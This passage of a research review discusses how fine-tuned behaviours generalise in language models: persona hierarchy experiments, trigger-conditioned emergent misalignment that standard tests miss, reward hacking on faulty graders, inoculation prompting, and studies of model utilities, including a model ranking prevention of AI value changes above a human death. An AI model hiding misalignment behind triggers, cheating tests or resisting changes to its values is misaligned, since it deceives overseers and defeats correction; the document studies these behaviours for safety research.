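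Under the Persona Hierarchy Model, a default persona influences every other character the language model plays. Training in a context close to the default persona should change that persona and so affect all the characters, while training in a distant context should change only the character played there.

In a small experiment that motivated the idea, Qwen3-4B was trained with no system prompt to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. When a system prompt told it to refuse, it still accepted 26 per cent, whereas the original model accepted none. Instructions evidently constrain the default behaviour without fully replacing it.

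To test the model more widely, they defined the narrowness of a lesson learned under a given system prompt as

narrowness = (rate of the behaviour under that prompt) − (average rate under other prompts).

Researchers taught models four behaviours: mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, agreeing with users' wrong arithmetic, and writing code that cheats on tests. They fine-tuned a separate model for each combination of behaviour, system prompt and base model. With 15 system prompts and two base models, this made 120 fine-tuned models. Before the training, they placed each system prompt in front of 10,000 web texts and averaged the model's activations. They measured a prompt's distance from the default persona as 1 minus the cosine between this average and the average with no system prompt.

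Changes learned under more distant prompts stayed narrower. Within each behaviour, the correlation between distance and narrowness averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

It is less clear that the distance measures persona. One of the system prompts was a string of random word fragments, and others were plain instructions, such as keeping the reasoning short. Perhaps lessons simply spread between contexts that the model represents similarly, as Li and colleagues found for individual questions. Comparing the two explanations directly could help. If similarity is enough, spread should depend on the distance between the training prompt and each test prompt. The Persona Hierarchy Model instead gives the distance to the default a special role. The pattern also holds for goblins, so it concerns how any habit spreads, whether or not it expresses a value.

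Zhao and colleagues then looked for the two levels of the hierarchy inside the network. They copied the original model's activations into a fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, either at the system prompt or at the markers that open the assistant's reply, which are the same in every context. Restoring the activations at the system prompt removed more of the behaviour when the model had learned it narrowly, and restoring those at the markers removed more when it had learned it broadly. In a model that had learned to cheat as "a helpful assistant", restoring the activations at the markers in layer 16 cut cheating from 72 to 46 per cent. Part of this result follows almost by definition, because a behaviour that appears only under one system prompt has to depend on that prompt.

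Their training experiments are better evidence. When they first taught a model something with no system prompt, what it later learned under other prompts spread further. When both stages trained the model to mention goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. That drop exaggerates the effect, because the first stage alone raised goblin mentions under other prompts to 46 per cent. But a first stage on goblins also reduced the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4 points, even though training on goblins doesn't teach sycophancy.

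They also deliberately moved a context closer to the default. Under a "playful mentor" prompt, they trained a model to reproduce the answers it would give to ordinary web text with no system prompt, which cut the context's distance from the default from 0.022 to 0.001. When the model then learned to cheat under the mentor prompt, the cheating spread completely, with narrowness falling from 18.5 to −0.1 points. The goblin behaviour stayed mostly confined, with narrowness falling only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so distance from the default can't be the only factor. A model playing the same mentor had written the goblin examples, and they may have suited that prompt better than any other.

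### A penalty that protects the default persona

If lessons spread because training changes the default persona, protecting that persona should keep them local. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding a KL penalty like the one Soligo and colleagues used, but applying it only to answers given with no system prompt. They trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins when prompted as "a helpful assistant". The penalty reduced goblin mentions under other prompts from 39 to 4.5 per cent of answers, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56 to 61 per cent. The penalty also protected personas it was never applied to, as the hierarchy predicts.

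They also tried the penalty in reinforcement learning, on programming problems with a faulty grader. The model could earn full marks by writing its own test function that always passed. After ordinary GRPO it did this in 42 to 55 per cent of answers, depending on the system prompt, and a prompt that forbade cheating didn't help. The penalty cut the rate to at most 0.2 per cent under all four prompts tested, while accuracy stayed about the same as after ordinary GRPO, at 43 to 45 per cent. A standard penalty on changes under the training prompt also eliminated the cheating, but lost most of the improvement in accuracy.

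The cheating disappeared under the training prompt too, so this result, though impressive for developers, isn't an example of confinement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can reward a cheat only after the model discovers it, and that the penalty makes this discovery less likely. The goblin experiment is more informative about separability, because the model did learn the behaviour and it stayed local.

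### Misbehaviour behind a trigger

A trigger is a cue in the prompt that switches on a learned behaviour. Earlier experiments had usually mixed triggered bad examples with ordinary good ones, which might have taught the model to limit the bad behaviour to prompts with the trigger. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, left out the good examples. Three models were trained only on bad medical advice, and every training request included the trigger, an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. When the models were then asked general questions, 12 to 23 per cent of their answers were misaligned if the prompt included this instruction, compared with at most 1 per cent if it did not.

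The triggers that Zhao and colleagues used leaked much more. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice with a fixed system message, such as a session number. The model gave misaligned answers 57 to 67 per cent of the time with the trigger and 28 to 49 per cent of the time under other prompts. Financial advice also leaked in Saxena's experiment, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The same Llama model gave misaligned answers there to 21 per cent of questions with the trigger and 14 per cent without it. Saxena attributes this to ideas such as risk and return being present throughout general knowledge. A simpler possible explanation is that one of the eight standard questions is about how to make money quickly. The default-persona penalty reduced the leakage to between 2 and 5 per cent and left the triggered rate about the same.

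Triggers can also arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a prompt described a user as bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

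They found the same with insecure code. After training on 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. A system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string raised this to 25 per cent. Mixing in ordinary chat had therefore hidden much of the misalignment from the usual tests. The same caveat applies to OpenAI's earlier threshold for insecure code in mixed datasets.

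Misalignment that appears only when a trigger is present is still broad. Dubiński and colleagues observed harmful advice, extreme views and deception on subjects unrelated to the training data. The bad traits appeared together even though the models had learned to separate contexts, as the persona hypothesis predicts. If the traits were fully separable, a model trained to poison fish recipes should misbehave only in fish recipes. A shared evaluator doesn't easily explain the pattern either, since a change to the evaluator should show under every prompt. However, training could have left the evaluator alone and changed only its input when the cue is present.

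The experiments also help settle whether the classroom request in the teaching control merely acts as a cue, as a referee suggested. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the control's data and put the standard questions in a classroom setting. Misaligned answers rose from almost none to 7.1 per cent, while a model trained on secure code stayed near zero, so the referee was partly right about GPT-4.1. In GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, the rate was only 0.3 per cent, and the assistant's apparent intent remains the better explanation for that model.

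### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting uses this dependence on context. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then remove that instruction when people use the model. Two teams published the idea in October 2025, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals. They also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This almost eliminated the broad misalignment, but the model still wrote insecure code without the prompt. A model can therefore learn the narrow habit with almost none of the broad misalignment.

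The same prompt also prevented misalignment when the training data expressed unpopular tastes, which are harmless. Tan and colleagues infer that GPT-4.1 associates such tastes with malice. The content of the prompt matters, since a similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors failed to prevent misalignment.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four other cases, including code that passes only the visible tests and persuasive but abusive replies on Reddit. Prompts that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training generally suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five comparisons. Small changes in wording could still make a prompt much less effective. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" reduced it much less.

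Inoculation may work because a prompt that permits the bad behaviour changes what the training examples imply about the assistant. Tan and colleagues propose a more mechanical explanation, that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising to the model, so training has less to change.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the prompt with a LoRA add-on, or adapter, which contains no instruction permitting the unwanted trait. They trained the adapter to produce that trait, froze its weights, and left it attached while they trained a second adapter on data that showed both the unwanted trait and a wanted one. They then removed the first adapter. Across nine set-ups, this strongly suppressed the unwanted trait and somewhat weakened the wanted one, although the margins of error were wide. The method also worked for abilities that no prompt could bring out. For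 example, a model trained this way only on French written in a cipher could write ordinary French but had not reliably learned the cipher.

The Bayesian version of the persona selection model can explain why the prompt works, but it has trouble explaining why the adapter does. In the earlier invented example, a saboteur was 40 times as likely as a conscientious assistant to slip in flawed code. A request for flawed code removes most of that difference, but an adapter leaves it unchanged and only raises the starting probability of a saboteur, say from 1 per cent to 99. Under Bayes' rule, each flawed program still multiplies the odds of a saboteur by 40, and that increase should remain after the adapter is removed.

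Gradient descent behaves differently. If the model stores the probability as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the push from one example is

push = (probability of a saboteur after the example) − (probability before it).

Without the adapter, the difference is 29 − 1, or 28 percentage points. With the adapter, it is about 1 point, because the model already predicts flawed code. The adapter results therefore favour the mechanical explanation over literal inference about intent. They don't count against the idea of personas, since the trait that training no longer needs to strengthen could still be a character.

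Reduced surprise doesn't explain everything either. In one model Wichers and colleagues tested, the prompts produced no cheating before training but still reduced the cheating the model learned. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, suggest another mechanism. A model may tie whatever it learns to any fixed text in the training prompts, and then show less of it when that text is missing. In five of their seven set-ups, irrelevant statements, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus, also suppressed some traits. When they used thousands of rewordings of an inoculation prompt, the wanted traits usually recovered, but the unwanted ones often did too. Riché and Warncke ran each condition only once, and they still think genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method succeeds.

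### What brings the behaviour back

An inoculated model often keeps the unwanted trait but shows it only when a prompt triggers it. Tan and colleagues found that even "You write secure code" could bring back the broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that makes it identify as Hitler when a question has a particular format, and inoculated it with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The persona almost disappeared without a system prompt. The training prompt brought it back nearly every time, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought it back, though less reliably.

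If the prompt's meaning determined which role the model took, an instruction with the opposite meaning should not have had this effect. Resemblance to the training context explains the effect better, and the hypothesis of no value structure predicts that such resemblance would matter. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this explanation with evidence from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. Prompts that revived an inoculated behaviour put the model in an internal state close to that of the training context, and this similarity predicted the revival better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational, and a shared internal state could include a shared persona.

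Saxena reads the evidence on triggers differently, concluding that models respond to a trigger's meaning. A Qwen model trained to begin its bad advice with "it looks like a duck" also gave misaligned answers when told to begin with "it quacks like a duck". But these phrases share most of their words, so they can't separate the effect of meaning from that of form, as the reversed Hitler prompt can.

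Several changes to training weaken such triggers. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously false answers under an inoculation prompt. The same prompt later produced misaligned answers 21.6 per cent of the time when another model had written the training answers, but 11.6 per cent when GPT-4.1 had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) narrows the range of triggers by mixing in good examples under neutral, unrelated and negated prompts.

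These differences may explain why inoculation looks more effective in some reports than in others. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that it cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in production reinforcement learning, where models reason before writing their own answers. Inoculation protects less well against the cheating itself. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) calls this protection partial, and in Zhao and colleagues' programming experiment, inoculated models still cheated in 23 to 45 per cent of answers.

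### Joining and separating traits on purpose

A 2026 proof of concept linked two unrelated traits. The experimenter trained an adapter on risky financial advice, which makes Qwen2.5-7B broadly misaligned, then froze the adapter's weights and attached it to the model. Further training of the underlying model made it love owls when the adapter was attached and behave normally when it was not.

With the adapter removed, the model seemed ordinary. But after fresh training on the financial advice, it named the owl as its favourite animal 91.7 per cent of the time. After training on two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment, it did so 64.2 and 74.2 per cent of the time. The owl preference was therefore linked at least partly to something the three kinds of training share. That could be a misaligned persona, but ruling out a general effect of fine-tuning would require a control trained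 on good advice.

The experimenter also tried to loosen the link between bad advice and broad misalignment. In each of five rounds, a new adapter learned bad medical advice, and training then adjusted the model underneath so that its answers outside medicine stayed like the original's, with or without the adapter. Fresh adapters trained on the resulting model gave these results:

| Subject of the bad advice | Misaligned answers to general questions, before and after | Bad answers on the subject itself, before and after |
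|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 26% → 11% | 56% → 46% |
| Finance | 50.9% → 26% | 90.3% → 91.9% |
| Sports | 21.5% → 8.9% | 89.5% → 90.8% |

The results for finance and sports are the most informative, because the rounds used only medical advice. Broad misalignment fell by about half or more, yet the model learned the narrow lessons as well as before. But when Nadaf removed the persona subspace during training, the narrow lesson disappeared too. Bad advice on different subjects apparently leads to broad misalignment through a partly shared mechanism, and training can weaken that mechanism while the model still learns the advice.

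The owl link counts as structure in one sense, even though a short training run can install or halve such a link, because one disposition did depend on another inside the model. A researcher who made a spillover matrix for this model would correctly find that training it on bad financial advice increases its fondness for owls. It would be a mistake to conclude that malice and owls belong together in any deeper way. A spillover matrix shows which links a model has now, but not whether they came from pre-training or from a short fine-tuning experiment.

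Testing durability would be one way to tell a habit from something deeper. An experimenter could strengthen the owl link until it matched the link between bad advice and malice, then measure how much training it takes to break each one. If both broke equally easily, the link to malice would look like another habit. Another test is whether a link recurs in models that different companies trained separately. The link between bad advice and malice appears in GPT, Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, while the love of owls appears only in models that someone trained to have it.

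## Do models have coherent preferences to begin with?

Researchers can also study a model's value structure without fine-tuning it, by checking whether its choices are consistent with one another. If a shared evaluator determines every choice, the model's choices about money, animals, politics and its own future should all fit one ranking.

### From choices to a scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to answer this question in *Utility Engineering*. They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed these to 23 models two at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, because some models favour a particular letter.

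The repeated answers give a probability for each pair, and from these the team fitted a utility model, a set of scores with one for each option. Theirs is of a type named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the value of option x on any one occasion as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and assumes that the option with the higher draw wins. It follows that

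P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. If both variances are 1 and x scores one point more than y, the position is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the language model should choose x 76 per cent of the time. With a gap of two points, it should choose x 92 per cent of the time.

A large gap in utility means that a choice is reliable, not necessarily that it is important. Someone who always takes a blue mug over an otherwise identical red one would show a large gap, but might not pay a penny extra for the blue one.

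The share of new choices that the scores predict correctly measures how coherent the preferences are. A good fit isn't trivial, because 500 options make 124,750 pairs and the utility model has only 1,000 numbers to adjust. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved steadily as language models got larger. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent. Larger models also scored a gamble closer to the average score of its possible outcomes, as standard decision theory recommends.

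*Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of utility model to check for damage. It measures "decisiveness", the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs, where P is the probability of choosing one option over the other. Fine-tuning often lowers decisiveness, which is 0 if every choice is a coin flip and 1 if every choice is certain. A pair with a 76 per cent preference contributes 0.52.

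Larger models could give more coherent answers without having preferences of their own. A post in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter argues that tests of values partly measure how well a model can infer the answer its grader wants. Larger models should be better at this and should also know more about what people generally prefer, which would make their answers more coherent.

That can't easily explain everything Mazeika and colleagues found, because it is hard to imagine a grader wanting some of the answers. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American.

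### When the model may decline to choose

The comparisons between nations are also where forced choice is most doubtful. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) investigated whether the cultural leanings that surveys find in language models are real or a product of the survey's design. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o chose a neutral option in every comparison once Khan and colleagues offered one. Without that option, a model with no preference still has to name a nation, and weak associations with the countries' names may decide which one. If those associations are stable, the utility model will record them as a preference, just as it would for the mugs.

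Mazeika and colleagues had considered another form of indifference. They noticed that models without a clear preference often answer "A" every time, or "B" every time, regardless of which option has that letter. Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, and it made the utility models noticeably better at predicting new choices. The method can therefore register indifference when a model expresses it through the position of the options, but not when the model breaks ties by the country's name.

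A better defence uses the numbers of lives. If the model were only breaking ties, its preference should matter only when the options are otherwise equal, so it should save two Americans over one Japanese person. But GPT-4o's fitted rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life implies that it would save the Japanese person.

But a high exchange rate needn't mean a strong preference between nations. Mazeika and colleagues describe the utility of N units of a good by a curve, a ln(N) + b. If two goods have the same a, they are equally valuable when

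N₁ / N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / a).

If b₂ − b₁ is 1.15 and a is 1, about three units of the first good are worth one of the second. Halving a to 0.5 raises the rate to ten to one. The same modest preference between nations therefore looks three times as extreme when the model's choices respond half as strongly to the number of lives. Some of the apparent contempt for Americans could come from this weaker response to quantity.

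GPT-4o may have chosen the neutral option because it was indifferent, or because it had learned a rule against ranking nationalities while still leaning towards some of them. People who sincerely endorse equal treatment can also discriminate. The choice shows that GPT-4o doesn't express the ranking when it has a neutral alternative, which helps predict its behaviour in ordinary use, but the ranking may still influence its answers when it has to choose.

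Graham and colleagues tried to measure consistency without this problem. They wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Models could answer freely or say that they had no view. The team sampled 20 answers to each question from each model, and another language model grouped them into positions, treating two positions as different only if no one could sincerely hold both. Across 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the answers were about as varied as if each model held 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers agreed on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions.

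This suggests that some of the inconsistency other researchers report comes from indifference or unclear questions. It is weaker evidence for a common scale, because post-training teaches models how to answer many questions of this kind, and a model could learn a consistent answer to each one separately. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of questions may favour models with standard post-training.

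### Better options that lose

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) tested whether models do this, using options from *Utility Engineering*. For each option they made a "ladder" of seven versions that differed in one desirable or undesirable property, with the original in the middle. After checks by people and by another language model, they kept 100 ladders. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each.

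Each ladder and comparison statement gives seven win rates, from the worst version to the best. A coherent model should satisfy

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of the sequences did. Nor did coherence rise with scale among OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, although letting them reason before answering helped all three:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Sequences in order, without reasoning | With reasoning |
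|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

These failures are compatible with the finding that large models almost never have cycles, because Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples at random, and most random triples contain options as different as a kayak and an asteroid. A ladder deliberately compares two nearly identical options with a third, which is where a cycle is most likely. Together, the results suggest that models rank options reliably only when the differences between them are large.

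A defender of utility models can also point out that the test is strict, because one small dip in six steps fails the whole sequence. If the steps were independent and equally reliable, a pass rate of 59.5 per cent would mean that about 92 per cent of individual steps were in order. The version's place on the ladder also helped to predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had held back. When models chose directly between two versions of the same option, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time.

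Random variation is a poor explanation for the dips, though. The experimenters set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer, so repeated trials should mostly agree. They report that the models usually chose decisively, with win rates near 0 or 1. The 92 per cent figure also overstates the models' coherence, because many steps must have been easy. If a comparison statement beats all seven versions, the sequence passes without testing the model's coherence.

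For the same reason, the test is a questionable way to rank models. A model that ignored the differences between versions would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but its average win rate hardly rose along the ladder. A base model had the lowest score, 10.1 per cent, although its win rates followed a smooth trend as closely as those of almost any other model. The team scored it by its exact probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure.

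The most serious problem for a single scale comes from combining the two kinds of comparison. Suppose a model is evenly split between A and B but chooses an improved A over the original 97 per cent of the time. With equal variances, a Thurstonian model predicts that the improved A will also beat B 97 per cent of the time. In the experiment, small improvements that were decisive in direct comparison often made no difference against a third option, or even made the improved option less likely to be chosen. The models can pick the better of two similar options, but the improvement doesn't seem to affect their other choices as it would if each option had a single score.

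The dips could also come from incomplete preferences. This reading is more charitable, although it means giving up the idea of a single ranking. Someone torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician will probably stay torn if the hospital offers slightly better pay, because they have no exact rate of exchange between the two careers. If a model's preferences are incomplete in the same way, something trivial in the wording could decide each choice.

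Ajayi and colleagues suggest instead that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. Their evidence is that results were worst for religion (one ladder) and personal freedom (three) and best for "life and species" (four), but these are too few ladders to conclude much from.

### The same question in a news article or a vlog

Mazeika and colleagues checked that their rankings held up under translation into other languages, typing errors, rewording and long passages of unrelated software logs. None of these changes gives the model a different task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared the results with those from asking the question without a writing task. They used 50 outcomes and let the models reason before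 choosing.

About 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the five tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions for the video blog and in none for the other three tasks.

In a related experiment, the five models judged countries on qualities such as culture and beauty. For one Llama model, changing the task altered the rankings significantly in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent for rewording the prompt and 5 per cent for changing the sampling temperature. All five models leaned more towards richer countries when they answered the question without a task than they did on average. Leaving out the task therefore creates another context with its own bias, so the usual way of measuring utilities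 does not reveal what a model prefers regardless of context.

However, the results support the utility approach for the broad ranking. Nuclear war, for example, stayed near the bottom whatever the model was writing. The rankings of the 50 outcomes in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, and an outcome typically moved only two or three places.

The exchange rates were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities differed by a factor of 2.47 between the two most extreme of five contexts, and typically by a factor of 1.55 between any two. Trhlik and colleagues measured utilities from a zero point of "no change", and ratios become unstable near zero. If one outcome has a utility of 2 and another moves from 0.1 to 0.2, their ratio halves although the second utility has barely changed. But even the rate between human lives and large sums of money,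 which this should affect less, varied by a factor of 1.89.

A deeper objection is that the models may have been choosing on someone else's behalf. A speechwriter who writes for politicians from two parties will favour different policies in each speech without changing their own mind. Trhlik and colleagues say they can't distinguish a shift in a model's preferences from a shift in its guess about what the user expects. The difference hardly matters for predicting behaviour, since the published article will contain the choice either way. But it matters a great deal for understanding how a model's values are organised, because a model with one fixed evaluator could still write differently for different readers.

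### Choosing an outcome and working for it

A model's ranking of outcomes might be perfectly coherent and still have little influence outside the questionnaire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted a utility model to each of seven language models' choices, and these utility models predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices. They then asked the language models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models, which didn't know what was at stake, judged which entry was better.

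| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, while the others show that the judges could tell better work from worse. A plea for effort improved the writing, so the models weren't already doing their best. Larger gaps in utility had no more effect than small ones, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than having nothing at stake.

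This is strong evidence that the fitted utilities don't act as incentives in such tasks, but weaker evidence that the models have no preferences. A conscientious translator also does equally good work for a client they like and one they merely tolerate. In three of the four sets of outcomes, the low-ranked outcome was still good, such as saving people of a less favoured nationality. The models did write worse when success would fund something harmful, so the consequences of a task can affect their work. But Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the effect may only reflect that training.

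Fitted utilities are better at predicting other choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted the advice models gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A utility model may therefore help predict what a language model will recommend or refuse, but be of very little use in predicting how hard it will work.

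Even the preferences a model shows through its choices don't always carry over from one setting to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from standard one-off choices with those inferred from strategic games. The one-off choices implied more concern for the partner's payoff and for the environment than the games did. The models might still have coherent preferences but play the games poorly, since a generous player who misjudges what the other will do may look selfish. But they might also have learned that a direct question about sharing calls for a generous answer, in which case the one-off choices measure how models respond to such questions rather than a general concern for others.

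### What a single ranking would reveal about the inside

If a future model passed all these tests, it would have one ranking that held across topics and tasks and predicted what it did. Either a shared evaluator, meaning a general representation of how good things are, or a single stable persona would explain this. A well-written fictional character makes consistent choices, so a model that always played the same character would have that character's ranking even without a shared evaluator.

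In a small demonstration, *Utility Engineering* had a model answer as various American politicians. The utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. One network can therefore produce very different rankings, and the fitted utilities describe whichever character is answering. The model's usual ranking may simply be that of its default persona.

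Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and they suggest overlapping pre-training data as the cause. Similar data could give different models a similar evaluator, a similar idea of how an assistant should answer, or similar knowledge of what most people want, so agreement between models doesn't establish that they have coherent preferences.

Poor coherence is just as ambiguous, because a shared evaluator would give inconsistent choices if the model interpreted the options differently each time. Incoherence does count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which every option has one fixed score used in all choices.

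Trhlik and colleagues found that the overall order of outcomes across six topics hardly changed between contexts, but the order within topics such as human life and animal welfare changed more. This is mild evidence against each topic having its own separate scale, which should make the order within topics stable and comparisons between topics erratic. The evidence is only mild because outcomes within a topic tend to be close in value, which makes them easier to reorder, and because ranking nuclear war as worse than losing a dollar requires very little of a shared scale.

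Fine-tuning can test the same question more directly. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on comparisons left out of the training rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Training on some choices therefore changed others consistently. But those comparisons used the same 373 outcomes as the training, so the model may simply have learned a new score for each outcome. A stricter test would be to change the model's preferences about one topic and check whether its choices between that topic and untrained ones shift by the amounts a single scale predicts.

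## Do different personas share one evaluator?

A language model playing a villain ranks tasks differently from the same model playing a helpful assistant. The model could have a separate internal mechanism for each character's preferences, or it could use one scale for both, with a task's score depending on the character. The model's choices alone can't show which is true, because either arrangement could produce the same two rankings. Gilg and colleagues therefore looked for a shared scale in the activations of two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

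They expect an evaluative representation to predict the model's choices, follow changes in its preferences, and control what it chooses. Prediction alone would be too easy a test, because if a model likes maths and avoids harmful requests, a probe that detects only maths and harm will predict its choices quite well.

### Predicting choices from a single task

Gilg and colleagues drew tasks from five public collections, which include real ChatGPT queries, competition maths and harmful requests. They let each model choose between pairs of tasks and fitted a utility to every task from the choices. They then gave the model each task on its own and recorded its activations h at the end of the user's message. The probe predicts the task's utility with a weighted sum:

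predicted utility = w · h + b

Training picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The weights define a direction in activation space, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector.

On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The probe works on one task at a time, so it can't be detecting the result of a comparison. The activations indicate how readily the model would choose a task before it is given an alternative.

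The activations might indicate the model's preferences only because they represent the topic. To check, the team trained the probe on 13 of 14 topics and tested it on the remaining one. They also trained a second probe on the output of a text-embedding model, which represents what a text means. The preference probe did better in both models, and by a wider margin on topics left out of training. But when it used activations from the end of the user's message, the text-embedding probe was better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Whether a model will choose a task can evidently be predicted fairly well from a good description of the task.

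### Changing the model's tastes

Changing a model's tastes while keeping the task the same can show whether a probe tracks the model's evaluation of the task or only a description of it. Gilg and colleagues used prompts such as "You hate cheese" and offered tasks such as a maths problem about cheese, so that the new dislike competed with the model's existing view of maths. The change in the probe's score correlated at 0.86 with the change in how often the model chose the task. The correlation was 0.88 when the prompt contained conflicting tastes, such as loving maths and hating cheese. Such a prompt doesn't specify which taste should take priority, but the probe's score still tracked the model's choices.

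A finer test used a ten-sentence biography as the prompt and changed a single sentence from fascination with a subject to boredom with it. The task on that subject came first among 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

The most striking change came from a prompt describing Damien Kross, a character who enjoys suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting. The team scored harmful requests and harmless rewrites of the same requests. On average, the harmful versions scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones with no persona prompt, but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. The requests were identical in both conditions, so a simple detector of harmful content should have scored the harmful versions lower both times.

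This reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when the probe used activations from the end of a reply that the experimenters had written for the assistant. The gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank towards zero without changing sign at the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen.

The vector also tracks more than how much the model likes a task. In Gemma, true statements scored 1.9 standard deviations higher on it than false ones. When a prompt told the model that it was a compulsive liar, false statements scored 1.84 standard deviations higher than true ones. Perhaps the vector represents how well something suits the current speaker, and falsehoods suit a liar.

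### Steering the choice

To test whether the preference vector controls Gemma's choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the model's activations at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. They scaled the vector to at most 6 per cent of the usual size of the activations. Depending on the vector's sign, Gemma chose a given task about 1 per cent or about 99 per cent of the time. They chose the 6 per cent limit after seeing some results, but at 5 per cent the vector already changed how often Gemma chose the task by 94 percentage points.

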